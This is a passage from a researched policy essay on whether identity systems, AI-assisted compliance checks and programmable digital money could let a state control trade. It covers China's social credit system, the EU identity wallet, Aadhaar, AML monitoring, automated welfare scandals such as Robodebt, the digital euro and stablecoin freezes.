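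Lin and Milhaupt also had data on the careers of directors and chief executives at 414 of the firms. They called a firm politically connected if at least one of these people had held a government or Communist Party post of a certain rank, and 54% of the 414 met that definition. They then used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how the score varied with one characteristic while holding others constant, including size, age, debt, profitability, state ownership, industry and city.

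Connected firms had higher total scores, but the advantage appeared only in the social responsibility component. The researchers found no evidence that connected firms obeyed the law any better. State ownership made no clear difference to the total score once they controlled for the other characteristics. Firms with more debt scored lower, and more profitable firms didn't score higher.

These results show an association, but the direction of cause is uncertain. A firm that gives generously to approved causes may also be more likely to recruit former officials. The career data ended in March 2018, three years before the scores. Large listed companies in Zhejiang, a rich province, may also not resemble the other three million businesses that the province had assessed.

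Lin and Milhaupt worry mainly about how the score could be used in the future. Local governments can change what earns points as policy changes, so a firm that wants a loan or a public contract has a reason to support whatever currently earns them. This would be a mild form of the power to direct. The incentive was probably weak for most of the sample in 2021, because 74% of the firms already had the top rating, "excellent", which required 850 points.

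### How much of the system is joined up, and how much uses AI

Record sharing is the weakest part of the Chinese system. MERICS counted 47 institutions involved in shaping the system, some with conflicting aims. In various industries, only 10% to 25% of blacklist records reached the central databases, and even the best-kept databases were less than 90% complete. MERICS took these figures from Schaefer's 2020 report, so the two studies aren't independent evidence for them. MERICS's own researchers also found a foreign company with a serious offence on one official platform and a clean record on another. Our building firm might well have won its school contract if the purchasing office had checked a platform that didn't list its offence.

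Both studies found very little AI. Schaefer knew of no case in which automatically collected data led to a penalty without a human official's involvement, and described the system's technology as much less sophisticated than people in China and abroad believed. MERICS found officials working with Excel spreadsheets and WeChat. Some cities uploaded their lists as images. In a 2021 revision of its law on administrative penalties, China also expressed the intention that people should evaluate digitally collected evidence.

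That evidence is now four to six years old, and AI has improved a great deal since. More recent changes in Beijing do involve automation, but it needs only fixed rules and a database. In the first half of 2026 the city cleared the records of 285,000 businesses, according to 央视新闻's *企业失信怎么补救？* (2026), a state television report. If a firm was listed for not filing its annual report, the system automatically removes it once it files. Some other records are deleted automatically after three years. The same software could also be used to add firms to the list.

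China uses AI far more in its security services than in its social credit system. MERICS distinguishes that system from police data platforms, the national camera networks and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, which are more secretive and much more invasive. The state could therefore have advanced tools for identifying people in the street while its tax offices and courts still struggle to exchange lists.

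### Digital identity in the EU and the UK

Stylman's essay argued that a single digital credential would let its issuer cut a person off from everything at once. The European Union's digital identity wallet is a large test of this claim, because its designers had to address the same worry. The wallet is a phone app that holds official credentials, like proof of identity, a driving licence or a diploma. A 2024 EU regulation requires each member state to offer its residents at least one wallet by the end of 2026. About a year later, banks and some other private businesses that must securely verify their customers' identity will have to accept the wallets.

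A person buying wine can use the wallet to prove that she is over 18 without showing her name or date of birth. Businesses that want to request data from wallets have to register and declare what they will ask for. The regulation bars the wallet's provider from collecting more information about its use than the service needs, and it requires a design that prevents the authorities that issue credentials from tracking where people show them. Cryptographers have criticised the early technical specifications because each credential carries a digital signature that its issuer can recognise. An issuer and a shop could still identify the customer by comparing their records, so her privacy would depend on the law and on the two not cooperating.

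The wallet is voluntary. The regulation forbids putting people without one at a disadvantage in public or private services or the job market, and it requires that other ways to prove identity remain available. A state may revoke a wallet only at the holder's request, after a security breach, or when the holder dies. As long as these rules hold, losing the wallet is an inconvenience, because the holder can show a passport instead. The wallet could still become compulsory in practice if businesses made every other method slow or expensive.

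In September 2025 the UK government announced a national digital ID that would be compulsory only for proving the right to work. The requirement was due to take effect by the end of the current Parliament, which can last until 2029. Nearly three million people signed a petition against the scheme. In January 2026 ministers dropped the requirement but kept the plan for digital right-to-work checks, for which workers could use other documents such as a passport. As of late 2026, neither the British nor the EU scheme is a condition of buying, selling or holding an account. AML rules already require banks in both places to identify their customers, so a digital ID would mainly change how they do so.

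### Fingerprints at the ration shop

An identity check can exclude people by accident, as well as letting a controller refuse them on purpose. India has the best evidence of accidental exclusion. Its Aadhaar system has given more than a billion residents a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints and iris scans. In 2018 India's Supreme Court allowed the government to require Aadhaar for welfare benefits but stopped it from requiring the number for bank accounts and mobile phones.

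The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar tested the system in Jharkhand, one of India's poorest states. Their paper *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020) concerns subsidised food, which households collect from licensed dealers. Some of this food never reaches them because dealers sell it elsewhere, a loss economists call leakage. The experiment covered 15 million beneficiaries, and the state agreed to introduce fingerprint checks in randomly chosen areas first. Comparing these areas with the rest shows the effect of the checks.

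The checks didn't reduce leakage. A fingerprint proves that the right person came to the shop, but the dealer can still give her less rice than he records. Collecting food became slightly more costly for the average household. Roughly a quarter of households hadn't linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand. They were legitimate beneficiaries, but they received 10% less food by value because that record was missing.

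In 2017 the state also began using the electronic records to decide how much grain to send each dealer. If a dealer should still have had stock according to the records, the state sent him less. Leakage now fell sharply, but so did the amount of food that households received. Between a fifth and a third of the government's saving came from households receiving less food. Since this second change wasn't randomised, its effects are less certain than those of the fingerprint checks.

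The experiment was about welfare, not ordinary shopping, where a customer can try another shop. But it suggests that the power of an identity system comes less from the check at the counter than from what officials later do with the records. It also suggests that a system that refused people by identity would exclude many by accident, even if the machines judging their conduct made no errors.

### Whether separate records can be joined later

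Someone who fears central control could accept everything above about China's messy lists but object that a government that has the pieces can assemble them when it likes. China's leaders do intend to join more of them. *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅关于健全社会信用体系的意见* (2025), issued by the central Party and government offices in March 2025, calls for a system with uniform rules and shared data that covers every type of organisation and person. Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) reports a further central document, which plans unified rules for evaluating companies and urges agencies to share more data.

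The pandemic showed how quickly separate systems can be integrated. China's health codes, phone-based passes that controlled people's movements, began as regional systems with their own standards. MERICS describes a steep learning curve as officials and technology companies worked out how to integrate them. AI should make the technical work easier. A current model can read a list that a city posted as an image, match misspelt company names and translate one agency's categories into another's, so much of the disorder that MERICS found in 2021 would be a smaller obstacle today.

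Formats were not the only obstacle. Agencies have their own interests and don't like giving up information, and better software doesn't give them a reason to share it. The Leiden University dissertation *Trust is good, control is better* traces the uneven shape of China's system to rivalry between bureaucracies and tension between central and local government. China published its main plan in 2014 and aimed to finish by 2020, but the financial regulator was still issuing trial rules for its own blacklist in July 2026 (姜, 2026, *金融监管总局规范严重失信主体名单管理*).

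So far, central government has also used common rules to limit local officials. It has narrowed the grounds for blacklisting, banned punishments for low personal scores and made it easier for firms to clear their records. A more unified system might treat the building firm more fairly than the present one. But the same government could reverse these limits after the records had been brought together in one place.

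Disorganised records offer some protection against centralised control by a single state, but only because offices have difficulty combining them, and a determined government or better technology can reduce that difficulty. The protection is much stronger against worldwide control. A Chinese company number is of little use to a bank in Brazil, and joining the two countries' records would take an agreement between governments that often don't trust each other.

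Legal and technical separation is harder to undo quietly. Governments could turn the EU wallet into a tool for refusing purchases, but they would first have to change the law in public to make the wallet compulsory, widen the grounds for revoking it and withdraw the alternatives. That would give opponents time to respond.

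## Judging compliance by machine

A government that had linked every record about a trader would still have to decide whether she had broken a rule. This is easy when, for example, a court has put her on a public list and a machine only has to match her identity with the entry. It is much harder to tell from her payments whether she is laundering money (disguising the proceeds of crime), because launderers try to make their payments look ordinary. Banks attempt this every day, so their anti-money-laundering (AML) systems are good evidence of how well machines can judge compliance.

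### From a cash deposit to a report

Suppose a market trader in the Netherlands pays €12,000 in cash into her account. When she opened the account, the bank verified her identity, looked up her business in the public register, compared her name with sanctions lists and gave her a risk rating.

The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, an industry paper, describes how Dutch banks monitor transactions after they go through. The bank therefore accepts the deposit, and an automated system then looks for signs of laundering. The system may use a fixed rule, such as flagging every cash deposit above €10,000. It may also use a machine-learning model, which finds patterns in past data and can weigh many facts together, such as how often the trader deposits cash and whether she then sends it to a high-risk country. Regular payments to government agencies can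 count in her favour.

If the system raises an alert, an analyst looks for an ordinary explanation, such as the trader having had a stall at a large festival. If the analyst can't reasonably rule out laundering, the bank reports the trader to the national financial intelligence unit, which investigates further and passes the reports it finds suspicious to the police. The bank must also limit its own risk, and may drop her as a customer even though nobody has proved a crime.

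Two features of this process matter for premise 2. People still decide whether to file a report, and the monitoring system doesn't refuse the payment. (Sanctions screening is different, since banks compare names with the lists before they release a payment.)

The models' training data is also a problem, because a bank rarely learns whether a customer was a criminal. It trains its models on substitutes instead, such as whether an analyst escalated the case or the bank filed a report. The Dutch Banking Association concedes that none of these is a gold standard. Training on them makes a model reproduce the bank's past suspicions, including the mistaken ones.

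### False alerts, missed crime and what AI has changed

Most alerts from traditional anti-money laundering rules are false. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025), a research review, cites another paper's figure of more than 95% for rule-based systems. The same sentence gives a false positive figure of "below 3%" for a newer model, but it's unclear whether that means 3% of alerts or 3% of lawful payments. A bank would welcome alerts that were 97% correct, but if it flagged 3% of its customers' lawful payments, it would have far more alerts than it could handle.

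Tests in working banks are more informative. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) describes a model that researchers tested at DNB, a Norwegian bank, and reported on in 2020. The model cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases. If nobody reviewed the other 20%, the bank missed them.

A more recent system looks for money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. It flags accounts, and a language model writes an explanation of each flag for the analysts. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports that 89% of the system's 302 monthly alerts were correct, compared with 61% of the 211 raised by the bank's existing rules. Correct alerts therefore roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269 a month, while false ones fell from about 82 to 33. However, the trial lasted one month and involved three analysts. "Correct" presumably reflects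 the analysts' view of each account, since a month is too short for the courts to have ruled on any of them.

The analysts said the explanations drew their attention to warning signs they didn't usually monitor. They also found a use for alerts about customers who had behaved suspiciously but hadn't yet made any bad transactions. Instead of dismissing these alerts, they could watch the accounts for a few weeks. This may well catch more mules, but it also extends suspicion to people who have done nothing wrong so far.

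Language models can therefore reduce the cost of the step that used to need the most skilled labour. An AI agent might eventually gather the records, write to the customer and draft the report. The Dutch Banking Association already includes semi-automatic case handling in its outline of the process, but it stresses that human analysts decide whether to report.

None of these figures shows how much laundering banks miss. The share of criminal money that states recover is a rough guide. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) that authorities in the EU finally confiscated about 1.1% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities worldwide seized or froze less than 1% of the money laundered through the financial system. Both estimates are old and depend on guesses about how much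 criminal money exists. The low recovery rates also reflect slow police work and failed prosecutions, as well as poor detection by banks. Even so, decades of compulsory monitoring have not given states much control over criminals' money.

### Why accurate detectors raise mostly false alarms

False alerts are common partly because laundering is rare. Imagine a payment system that handles one billion payments a day, of which 10,000 are illicit. A detector catches 95% of the illicit payments and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the lawful ones. It raises 9,500 true alerts and about a million false ones. The share of alerts that are right is

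9,500 ÷ (9,500 + 999,990) ≈ 0.9%.

So more than 99 of every 100 flagged payments are lawful, even though the detector wrongly flags only one lawful payment in a thousand. Statisticians call this a base-rate effect because the result depends on how common unlawful payments are among all payments.

Catching more criminals hardly helps. A detector that caught all 10,000 illicit payments would still be right in only about 1% of its alerts. Reducing the false-positive rate, the share of lawful payments it flags, makes a much bigger difference:

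| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,000,000 | 9,500 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | about 100,000 | 9,500 | 8.7% |
| 0.001% | about 10,000 | 9,500 | 48.7% |
| 0.0001% | about 1,000 | 9,500 | 90.5% |

At the highest rate in the table, human review is too expensive to be practical. If each alert took 20 minutes to review, a million alerts would take about 42,000 analysts a full eight-hour day. Cheap AI review could change this. Suppose an AI reviewer correctly dismissed 99% of the false alerts and kept 95% of the true ones. About 10,000 false and 9,000 true alerts would remain, so nearly half would be correct. That share is about the same as if the original detector were a hundred times less likely to flag a lawful payment.

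This calculation assumes that the reviewer gets new information. If it sees only the data that misled the detector, it will probably repeat many of its mistakes. If a payment record doesn't show that the trader worked at a festival, even a highly intelligent reviewer can't learn that from the record. An AI reviewer with access to her tax returns, messages and location could do better, so a controller who wants accurate judgements has a reason to collect more data.

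The mule-detection system is right 89% of the time, while the imaginary detector is right less than 1% of the time. One likely reason is that the system assesses accounts, which contain months of behaviour, rather than single payments. It also raises only about 300 alerts a month, so it can flag only the most suspicious cases. A machine that had to approve or refuse every payment at the till would have a fraction of a second for each one and could not leave any undecided.

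The base-rate effect also weakens as a rule covers more payments. If the state banned something that accounted for one payment in a hundred, the original detector would produce 9.5 million true alerts a day and about 990,000 false ones, so about 91% of its alerts would be correct. Machines are therefore likely to enforce a ban on something common, like buying foreign goods, more accurately than they find a few thousand launderers.

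### A controller who accepts mistakes

A controller who doesn't mind punishing innocent people could refuse every payment the detector flagged, but the errors would still disrupt lawful business. If errors fell at random at the 0.1% rate, a person who made two payments a day would have about a 52% chance of at least one wrongful refusal in a year. A manufacturer whose product depended on 500 separate payments would have about a 39% chance that at least one of them failed. If a supplier couldn't pay for screws, for example, the manufacturer's customers might have to wait for a machine. But a rich and determined government could probably tolerate the disruption, because 99.9% of lawful payments would still go through and people could retry many of the others.

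Closing an account after every flag would be far worse. The detector would cause up to a million wrongful closures a day, or 365 million a year if it never flagged the same person twice. Many of those people would be employers, suppliers or tenants, so the closures would also harm people who were never flagged. The controller could limit the damage by exempting important firms, punishing only repeated flags or employing staff to hear complaints. Each of these measures would make the system more selective or more dependent on people.

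Frequent errors would push law-abiding people towards cash and other ways round the system, but people who want to be paid would still have a reason to obey. In the example, an illicit payment fails 95% of the time and a lawful one 0.1% of the time.

Premise 2 is therefore less of a barrier to control than it first appears. The need for accuracy is an obstacle mainly for a controller who wants to find rare, hidden offences without disrupting ordinary trade.

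### Three benefit systems that accused the wrong people

Governments have tolerated high error rates for years, including governments that had no wish to persecute anyone. The three systems below all dealt with welfare benefits, and none needed advanced AI.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with what they had told the benefits office. A woman might have earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second. Spread over 26 fortnights, her income appeared to be A$1,000 a fortnight all year. She had truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the software treated the difference as a possible overpayment. If she couldn't explain it with enough evidence, she owed a debt.

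The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it, as the Federal Court of Australia recorded in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It took money from benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. A public inquiry linked at least three suicides to the scheme, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

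The scheme drew early warnings. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary from Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes that it faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. A tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging, and the government had legal advice that the method was unlawful. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled another department while the plan was being prepared in 2015, and that a second had in 2017 misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. It referred neither official for prosecution, because there was not enough admissible evidence.

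Court cases finally forced the government to stop. Victims also brought a class action on a no-win, no-fee basis. The first settlement, in 2021, provided A$112 million on top of refunds. The inquiry then uncovered new documents, and in June 2026 the court approved up to A$475 million more. According to its judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the last payments are expected by July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

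Michigan's MiDAS, an automated unemployment insurance system, began deciding fraud cases in October 2013. Claimants in a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, alleged that it averaged income over the weeks of a quarter and could treat not answering an online questionnaire within ten days as fraud. The state then took wages and tax refunds from people it had accused.

The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. The often quoted error rate of 93% applies only to findings that no human had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The automatic decisions ended in August 2015, but compensation took much longer. The United Auto Workers and several individuals settled a lawsuit with the state in 2017 (Michigan Public, *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment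 fraud claims*, 2017). In a separate class action, filed in 2015, the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that victims could claim damages. A judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS started. Michigan Public (2022) reported that not everyone MiDAS had wrongly accused would qualify.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, people made the final decisions. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which benefit claims officials should examine. Amnesty International explained in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk and gave officials no reasons for a high score. Under a severe rule that made the harm worse, officials often demanded the entire year's benefit back if a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her whole share of the childcare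 costs. A gap of a few hundred euros could lead to a debt of €10,000 or more.

The Dutch authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The national ombudsman called for compensation for one group in 2017, but the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Parents and their lawyers, journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, and a few members of parliament kept pressing the government to act. The government resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair. Parents were still being compensated years later.

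Better AI would not necessarily have prevented this, because a perfectly accurate machine would have calculated the same false averages in Australia and applied the same severe rule in the Netherlands. The software made it easy to accuse people, but anyone who wanted to dispute an accusation still had to find old payslips, write letters and often hire a lawyer. That imbalance would also help a controller who wanted to exclude people from trade. In Australia and the Netherlands, courts, journalists and elected politicians eventually corrected it.

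### State AI systems in democracies and autocracies

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems to see whether the features that help a government act in an authoritarian way differ between political regimes. They wanted a range of regimes, and chose systems with credible evidence that they used AI, a role in surveillance or predictive policing, and enough public documentation in English. They examined ten stages of each system, from the original idea through testing and oversight to present use.

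| System | Where | Purpose | Some of the problems they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads car number plates | Vague reasons for searches make audits ineffective |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Identify suspects in public | Operators have wide discretion |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Flags possible welfare fraud | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often in tests |
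| Lavender | Israel, used in Gaza | Recommends people as military targets | 10% error margin; reports of 20-second human checks |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Combines personal data for policing | Arbitrary signs of guilt; targets Uyghurs |
| Sfera | Moscow | Takes metro fares by facial recognition | Police used it to detain protesters |

The Israeli army says its analysts verify that each target meets the legal criteria.

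Sania and colleagues found the harmful features in democracies and autocracies alike, though they had expected them to vary greatly with the type of regime. They call a system centralised if the executive controls it and it draws on many sources of data. The Chinese and Russian systems were the most centralised, and few institutions had the power to block or limit them. Flock Safety was the most fragmented. Businesses, residents' associations and police forces run its cameras separately, so it's unclear who is responsible for abuse, and no single decision can shut the network down. Private owners can also pass data to the police informally, which helps federal agencies get around state laws.

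This weakens the hope that scattered records will protect people. Separate owners can still share data, and the separation makes them harder to supervise. It doesn't follow that fragmented systems are as dangerous as centralised ones. Sania and colleagues didn't measure how much harm each system did, and they left for later research the features that might prevent it. Six cases, chosen partly because information about them was available, also can't show how common such problems are.

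Only Sfera involves payments. Its operators introduced it as a convenient way to pay metro fares, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Passengers could still pay normally, but they were in danger because paying, or just passing a camera, showed the police where they were.

The Xinjiang platform supports the point about controllers who tolerate errors. It collects data with advanced image recognition, but investigators found that simple rules determined whom to detain. Amsterdam, by contrast, abandoned SlimmeCheck after a pilot in which it performed worse than the existing process.

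## Digital money that can refuse a payment

A bank's software can flag a trader as suspicious and still let her next payment go through, since most laundering checks happen afterwards. Her purchases are controlled only if something blocks the payment automatically, which is premise 3. Critics of CBDCs expect central banks to do this by building the refusal into the money itself.

### How a restricted coin would refuse a purchase

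Programmable money carries its own spending rules. It differs from a programmable payment, which is an ordinary payment that software triggers when set conditions are met. For example, a tenant might tell her bank to pay the rent on the first of each month. The software controls when the money moves, but the landlord can spend it on anything.

People often use "programmable money" for two different things. A post on a London School of Economics business blog quotes Robert Sams, the founder of a blockchain company. Sams found that ordinary financial firms used the phrase for automated instructions to bank accounts, while the crypto industry used it for digital cash controlled by a program. Aleksi Grym of the Bank of Finland thought a normal person would call it "conditional payment".

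Suppose a government pays a woman €100 in digital coins that can buy only food and expire at the end of March. She tries to buy an €8 bottle of wine. The wallet app on her phone requests a transfer to the shop, and she enters a PIN to prove the coins are hers. Software then checks the purchase against the coins' rule. Wine doesn't count as food, so the transfer isn't entered in the ledger that records who owns which coins. The shop doesn't receive the €8, and the till shows that the payment was refused.

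A rule against buying particular goods needs information that most payment systems don't have. A card payment normally gives the bank the shop's name, its type of business and the total, but not the items bought. Blocking payments to wine merchants is therefore simple, but blocking wine purchases in supermarkets would require every till to send a list of items. The easiest restrictions to automate concern the date, the type of shop or the buyer's identity, and none of these needs AI.

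China has already tried two of these. In October 2020 the city of Shenzhen ran a lottery that gave 50,000 residents 200 yuan each in e-CNY, China's digital currency. They could spend it only at participating shops in one district, and the city took back whatever they hadn't spent within a week. The lottery showed that a state can issue digital money that expires, although the e-CNY that people load from their own bank accounts doesn't.

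Other central banks are also interested. In Central Banking's 2026 survey, *Two in five CBDCs designed to be programmable*, eight of the 19 central banks that answered a question about programmability said their design for a retail CBDC (one for the general public) included it. The sample is small, and over half of the projects were still at the research stage. Some of the eight may also have had automatic rent payments in mind.

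### What Carstens said about "absolute control"

Stylman and other critics quote Agustín Carstens as proof of what central banks intend. Carstens, then head of the BIS, was speaking in October 2020 at an online seminar of the International Monetary Fund (IMF's *Cross-Border Payments*, 2020). According to FXStreet's *Bank of international settlements chief talks “absolute control* (2021), he said that nobody knows who is using a $100 bill. He then said that with a CBDC, the central bank would have "absolute control on the rules and regulations" for its use, and the technology to enforce them. The UN's video archive has the same sentence.

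The discussion was about payments between countries, including the concern that people in a small country might abandon their own currency for a foreign digital one. The news site CryptoNewz's *While China Is Already Testing CBDC* reports that Carstens said such use would need the approval of that country's central bank. In the IMF's own account, he argued that CBDCs were not in themselves a threat to the international monetary system, because central banks would have control.

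The remark is narrower in this context, but it is still reason for concern. The comparison with a $100 bill applies to shoppers as much as to foreign trade, and the Spanish-language site CriptoNoticias quotes him calling the greater degree of control good news. Critics are right that he described a real capability and welcomed it, but he wasn't announcing a plan, and the BIS can't issue money to the public. The systems central banks have designed since then are better evidence of what they intend.

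### The digital euro

The European Central Bank (ECB) has the most advanced plans for a digital currency of any large Western central bank, but the law behind them is still a draft. In its negotiating position, the European Parliament (2026) wrote, "The digital euro shall not be programmable money." It defined programmable money as units whose built-in logic makes some of them less interchangeable than others, and an explanatory passage gives the examples of coins that buy only certain goods or that expire. Parliament would allow conditional payments if the payer and the payee have agreed the conditions, but nobody could use them to restrict the money indirectly. The UK government and the Bank of England also promised in January 2024 not to program a digital pound.

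The ban would outlaw the food-only coin. But the ECB would have to build a function that sets money aside for a later conditional payment, so its software would contain part of what is needed to restrict spending, and the barrier to programmable money would be mostly legal.

Under the draft, people would open digital euro accounts with banks and other payment companies and would have no direct relationship with the central bank. When a customer paid online, her bank would know who she was, but the ECB's ledger would record the transfer under an identifier that only her bank could connect to her name. The draft requires a design that prevents the ECB and national central banks from identifying individual users. The European Parliament's *Establishment of the digital euro* (2026), an official summary, repeats that the ECB should never have access to anyone's personal identification data.

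This protects her from a curious official at the central bank, but less from a government that can give orders to both the banks, which would hold the names, and the central bank, which would hold the ledger. The draft calls for advanced cryptography that makes payments hard to link to each other. How much this would help depends on the design, which isn't final.

Offline payments would be much closer to cash. The customer would load money onto a phone or card with a secure chip and hold it near the shop's device, and the money would pass from one chip to the other without going through a bank or a central ledger. Neither the bank nor the ECB could keep a record of the payment. The bank would record only the time and amount of each loading or unloading, and the device and account used, and would have to give this information to the financial intelligence unit on request. Nobody at the centre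 could refuse a purchase as it happened. A controller could still refuse to load the device, or set the limits so low that offline payments became useless. The draft leaves part of the decision on limits to the European Commission, which could lower them to prevent money laundering.

Online digital euro payments could be refused even though the digital euro isn't programmable money. Banks would have to check all their digital euro customers against the EU's sanctions lists at least once a day, but not during each payment. A central fraud system would also assess the risk of every online payment before it reached the ledger, and warn the banks. The draft limits the system's automated measures to fraud prevention, but technically the system would be a single point that examined all online payments and could influence whether they went through, which is close to what premise 3 requires.

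The digital euro would also be a poor replacement for all other money. People could hold only a limited amount. Firms could hold the digital euros they received for no more than 24 hours, so a shop would still need an ordinary bank account. The draft presents the currency as a complement to cash and requires states to keep cash accessible.

The European Parliament voted by 416 to 169, with 22 abstentions, to open negotiations on the digital euro with the member states' governments, the campaign group Positive Money Europe reported on 9 July in *EU Parliament sends digital euro into final negotiations* (2026). In November Piero Cipollone of the ECB's Executive Board urged both sides to finish by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Urges EU Lawmakers to Complete Euro Cash and Digital Euro Rules* (2026), which gives 2029 as a possible date of issue. The ECB published a progress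 report on 2 December and plans a pilot for the second half of 2027, with 36 payment companies taking part and central bank staff as the customers (The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed*). The money in the pilot won't be legal tender (The Paypers' *ECB digital euro progress report sets path to 2027 pilot*).

### The American ban

The United States, by contrast, has moved to block a CBDC. On 23 January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14178, which directed federal agencies to stop all work on issuing or promoting a CBDC and to support private digital dollars (Baker McKenzie, 2026). A later president could easily revoke the order, so opponents of CBDCs also wanted a statute. The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, enacted in July 2026, prohibits the Federal Reserve from issuing a CBDC, directly or through an intermediary, until the end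 of 2030, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

The ban doesn't cover every kind of digital dollar. Lee Reiners, who teaches at Duke, points out in the university's *The CBDC Conspiracy Theory That Became Law* (2026) that the ban borrows a definition covering only money on a distributed ledger, a record that many computers keep jointly. A digital dollar on one central computer apparently wouldn't be banned. The trade publication Ledger Insights reports in *Bipartisan US Housing bill bans CBDC til 2030* that the ban also doesn't cover digital money for use only between banks.

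Reiners doesn't support a digital dollar, but he argues that Congress banned something nobody was building. The Federal Reserve had no budget, timetable or legal authority for one, and its leaders had said repeatedly that they wouldn't go ahead without Congress. He thinks the fear spread partly because it was useful to crypto firms, which didn't want a public competitor to their own digital dollars, and to banks, which didn't want to lose deposits. Those interests explain the money behind the campaign, but they are weak evidence about whether the fear is right. A government with no plan today could make one later, and the ban will expire.

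The America First Policy Institute's *Save Your Bank Account Bill, Now Law* (2026) welcomed the law for stopping the federal government from controlling Americans' money through a central bank digital currency. The law does not change the government's existing powers over bank accounts.

### Launched currencies that few people use

Most central banks are studying a central bank digital currency (CBDC), but few have issued one. A BIS survey, *Advancing in tandem* (2025), found that 85 of 93 central banks were exploring one in 2024. In its report on the survey, Unlock Blockchain names three live retail systems, in the Bahamas, Jamaica and Nigeria, and says retail projects continue to struggle. China's e-CNY is much larger than any of them, though China has long described it as a pilot.

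Nigeria launched the eNaira in October 2021. A year later, people had downloaded about 860,000 wallets, equal to 0.8% of the country's active bank accounts, and 98.5% of the wallets were idle in any given week, according to Jookyung Ree's IMF paper *Nigeria's eNaira, One Year After* (2023). At first only people with bank accounts could join, and they could already send money by phone. Customers had little reason to get the eNaira because few shops accepted it, and few shops accepted it because so few customers used it.

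Early in 2023 Nigerians had a much stronger reason to use the eNaira. The central bank was replacing the country's banknotes and didn't supply enough new ones, so people queued for hours to get cash. The number of eNaira wallets jumped to about 13 million, by the central bank's count. But many people used bank transfers and private payment apps instead, and a year later the eNaira was still less than 1% of the currency in circulation.

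China's government has more power to promote its digital currency, but Reiners notes that the e-CNY has still struggled to displace the private payment apps Alipay and WeChat Pay. The e-CNY handled about 16.7 trillion yuan between the start of its trials and late 2025, while payment companies such as Alipay and WeChat Pay process more than 300 trillion yuan a year. In January 2026 banks began paying interest on e-CNY balances and treating them as their own debts to customers, which makes the currency more like an ordinary deposit.

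Low use limits what a controller could do through a CBDC today, because refusing a payment in eNaira would hardly inconvenience anyone. Low use gives less protection against a state willing to ban the alternatives. China hasn't needed a ban to control payments, since it can already give orders to Alipay, WeChat Pay and the banks.

### Private digital dollars that the issuer can freeze

Private companies issue the most widely used digital money with a built-in ability to refuse payments. These are stablecoins, tokens that aim to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The two largest are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC. Anyone can hold them at an address, a string of characters on a blockchain, without opening an account with the issuer.

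The issuers keep a list of blocked addresses in the token's software. If Tether adds an address to the list, the software rejects any attempt to move USDT from it. The owner can still see the tokens but can't spend them, wherever they live and even if their bank or government objects. Tether can also destroy the frozen tokens and issue new ones to a victim of theft.

Tether froze about $3.3 billion at 7,268 addresses between 2023 and 2025, according to AMLBot, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Circle froze about $109 million at 372 addresses over the same period. For comparison, more than $180 billion of Tether's USDT was in circulation at the end of 2025. The issuers usually act at the request of police or courts, or to help victims of hacking. Tether has been much more willing than Circle to freeze money before a court orders it.

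US law now requires this ability. The GENIUS Act became law in July 2025 and set the first federal rules for stablecoins (Payment Expert (2026)). A licensed issuer must be technically able to obey lawful orders to seize, freeze or destroy its tokens, or to block their transfer. Foreign issuers need the same ability before American exchanges can offer their tokens. An order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision and be open to review or appeal. These rules take effect by January 2027.

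Opponents of a CBDC therefore helped clear the way for private dollars that a government can order frozen. The housing law exempts currency that is "open, permissionless, and private" from the ban, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Congressional Housing Bill Includes Central Bank Digital Currency (CBDC) Kicker*, but Reiners notes that this doesn't describe every regulated stablecoin.

Stablecoins are good evidence that automatic refusal can work across borders, but weaker evidence for control over everyday commerce, because relatively few people buy groceries with them. A holder who expects to be blocked can also switch to Bitcoin, which has no issuer to freeze it, before his address is on the list. And the issuer often doesn't know who owns an address, so somebody has to connect a person to an address before the issuer can block him.

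### The Australian card that refused alcohol

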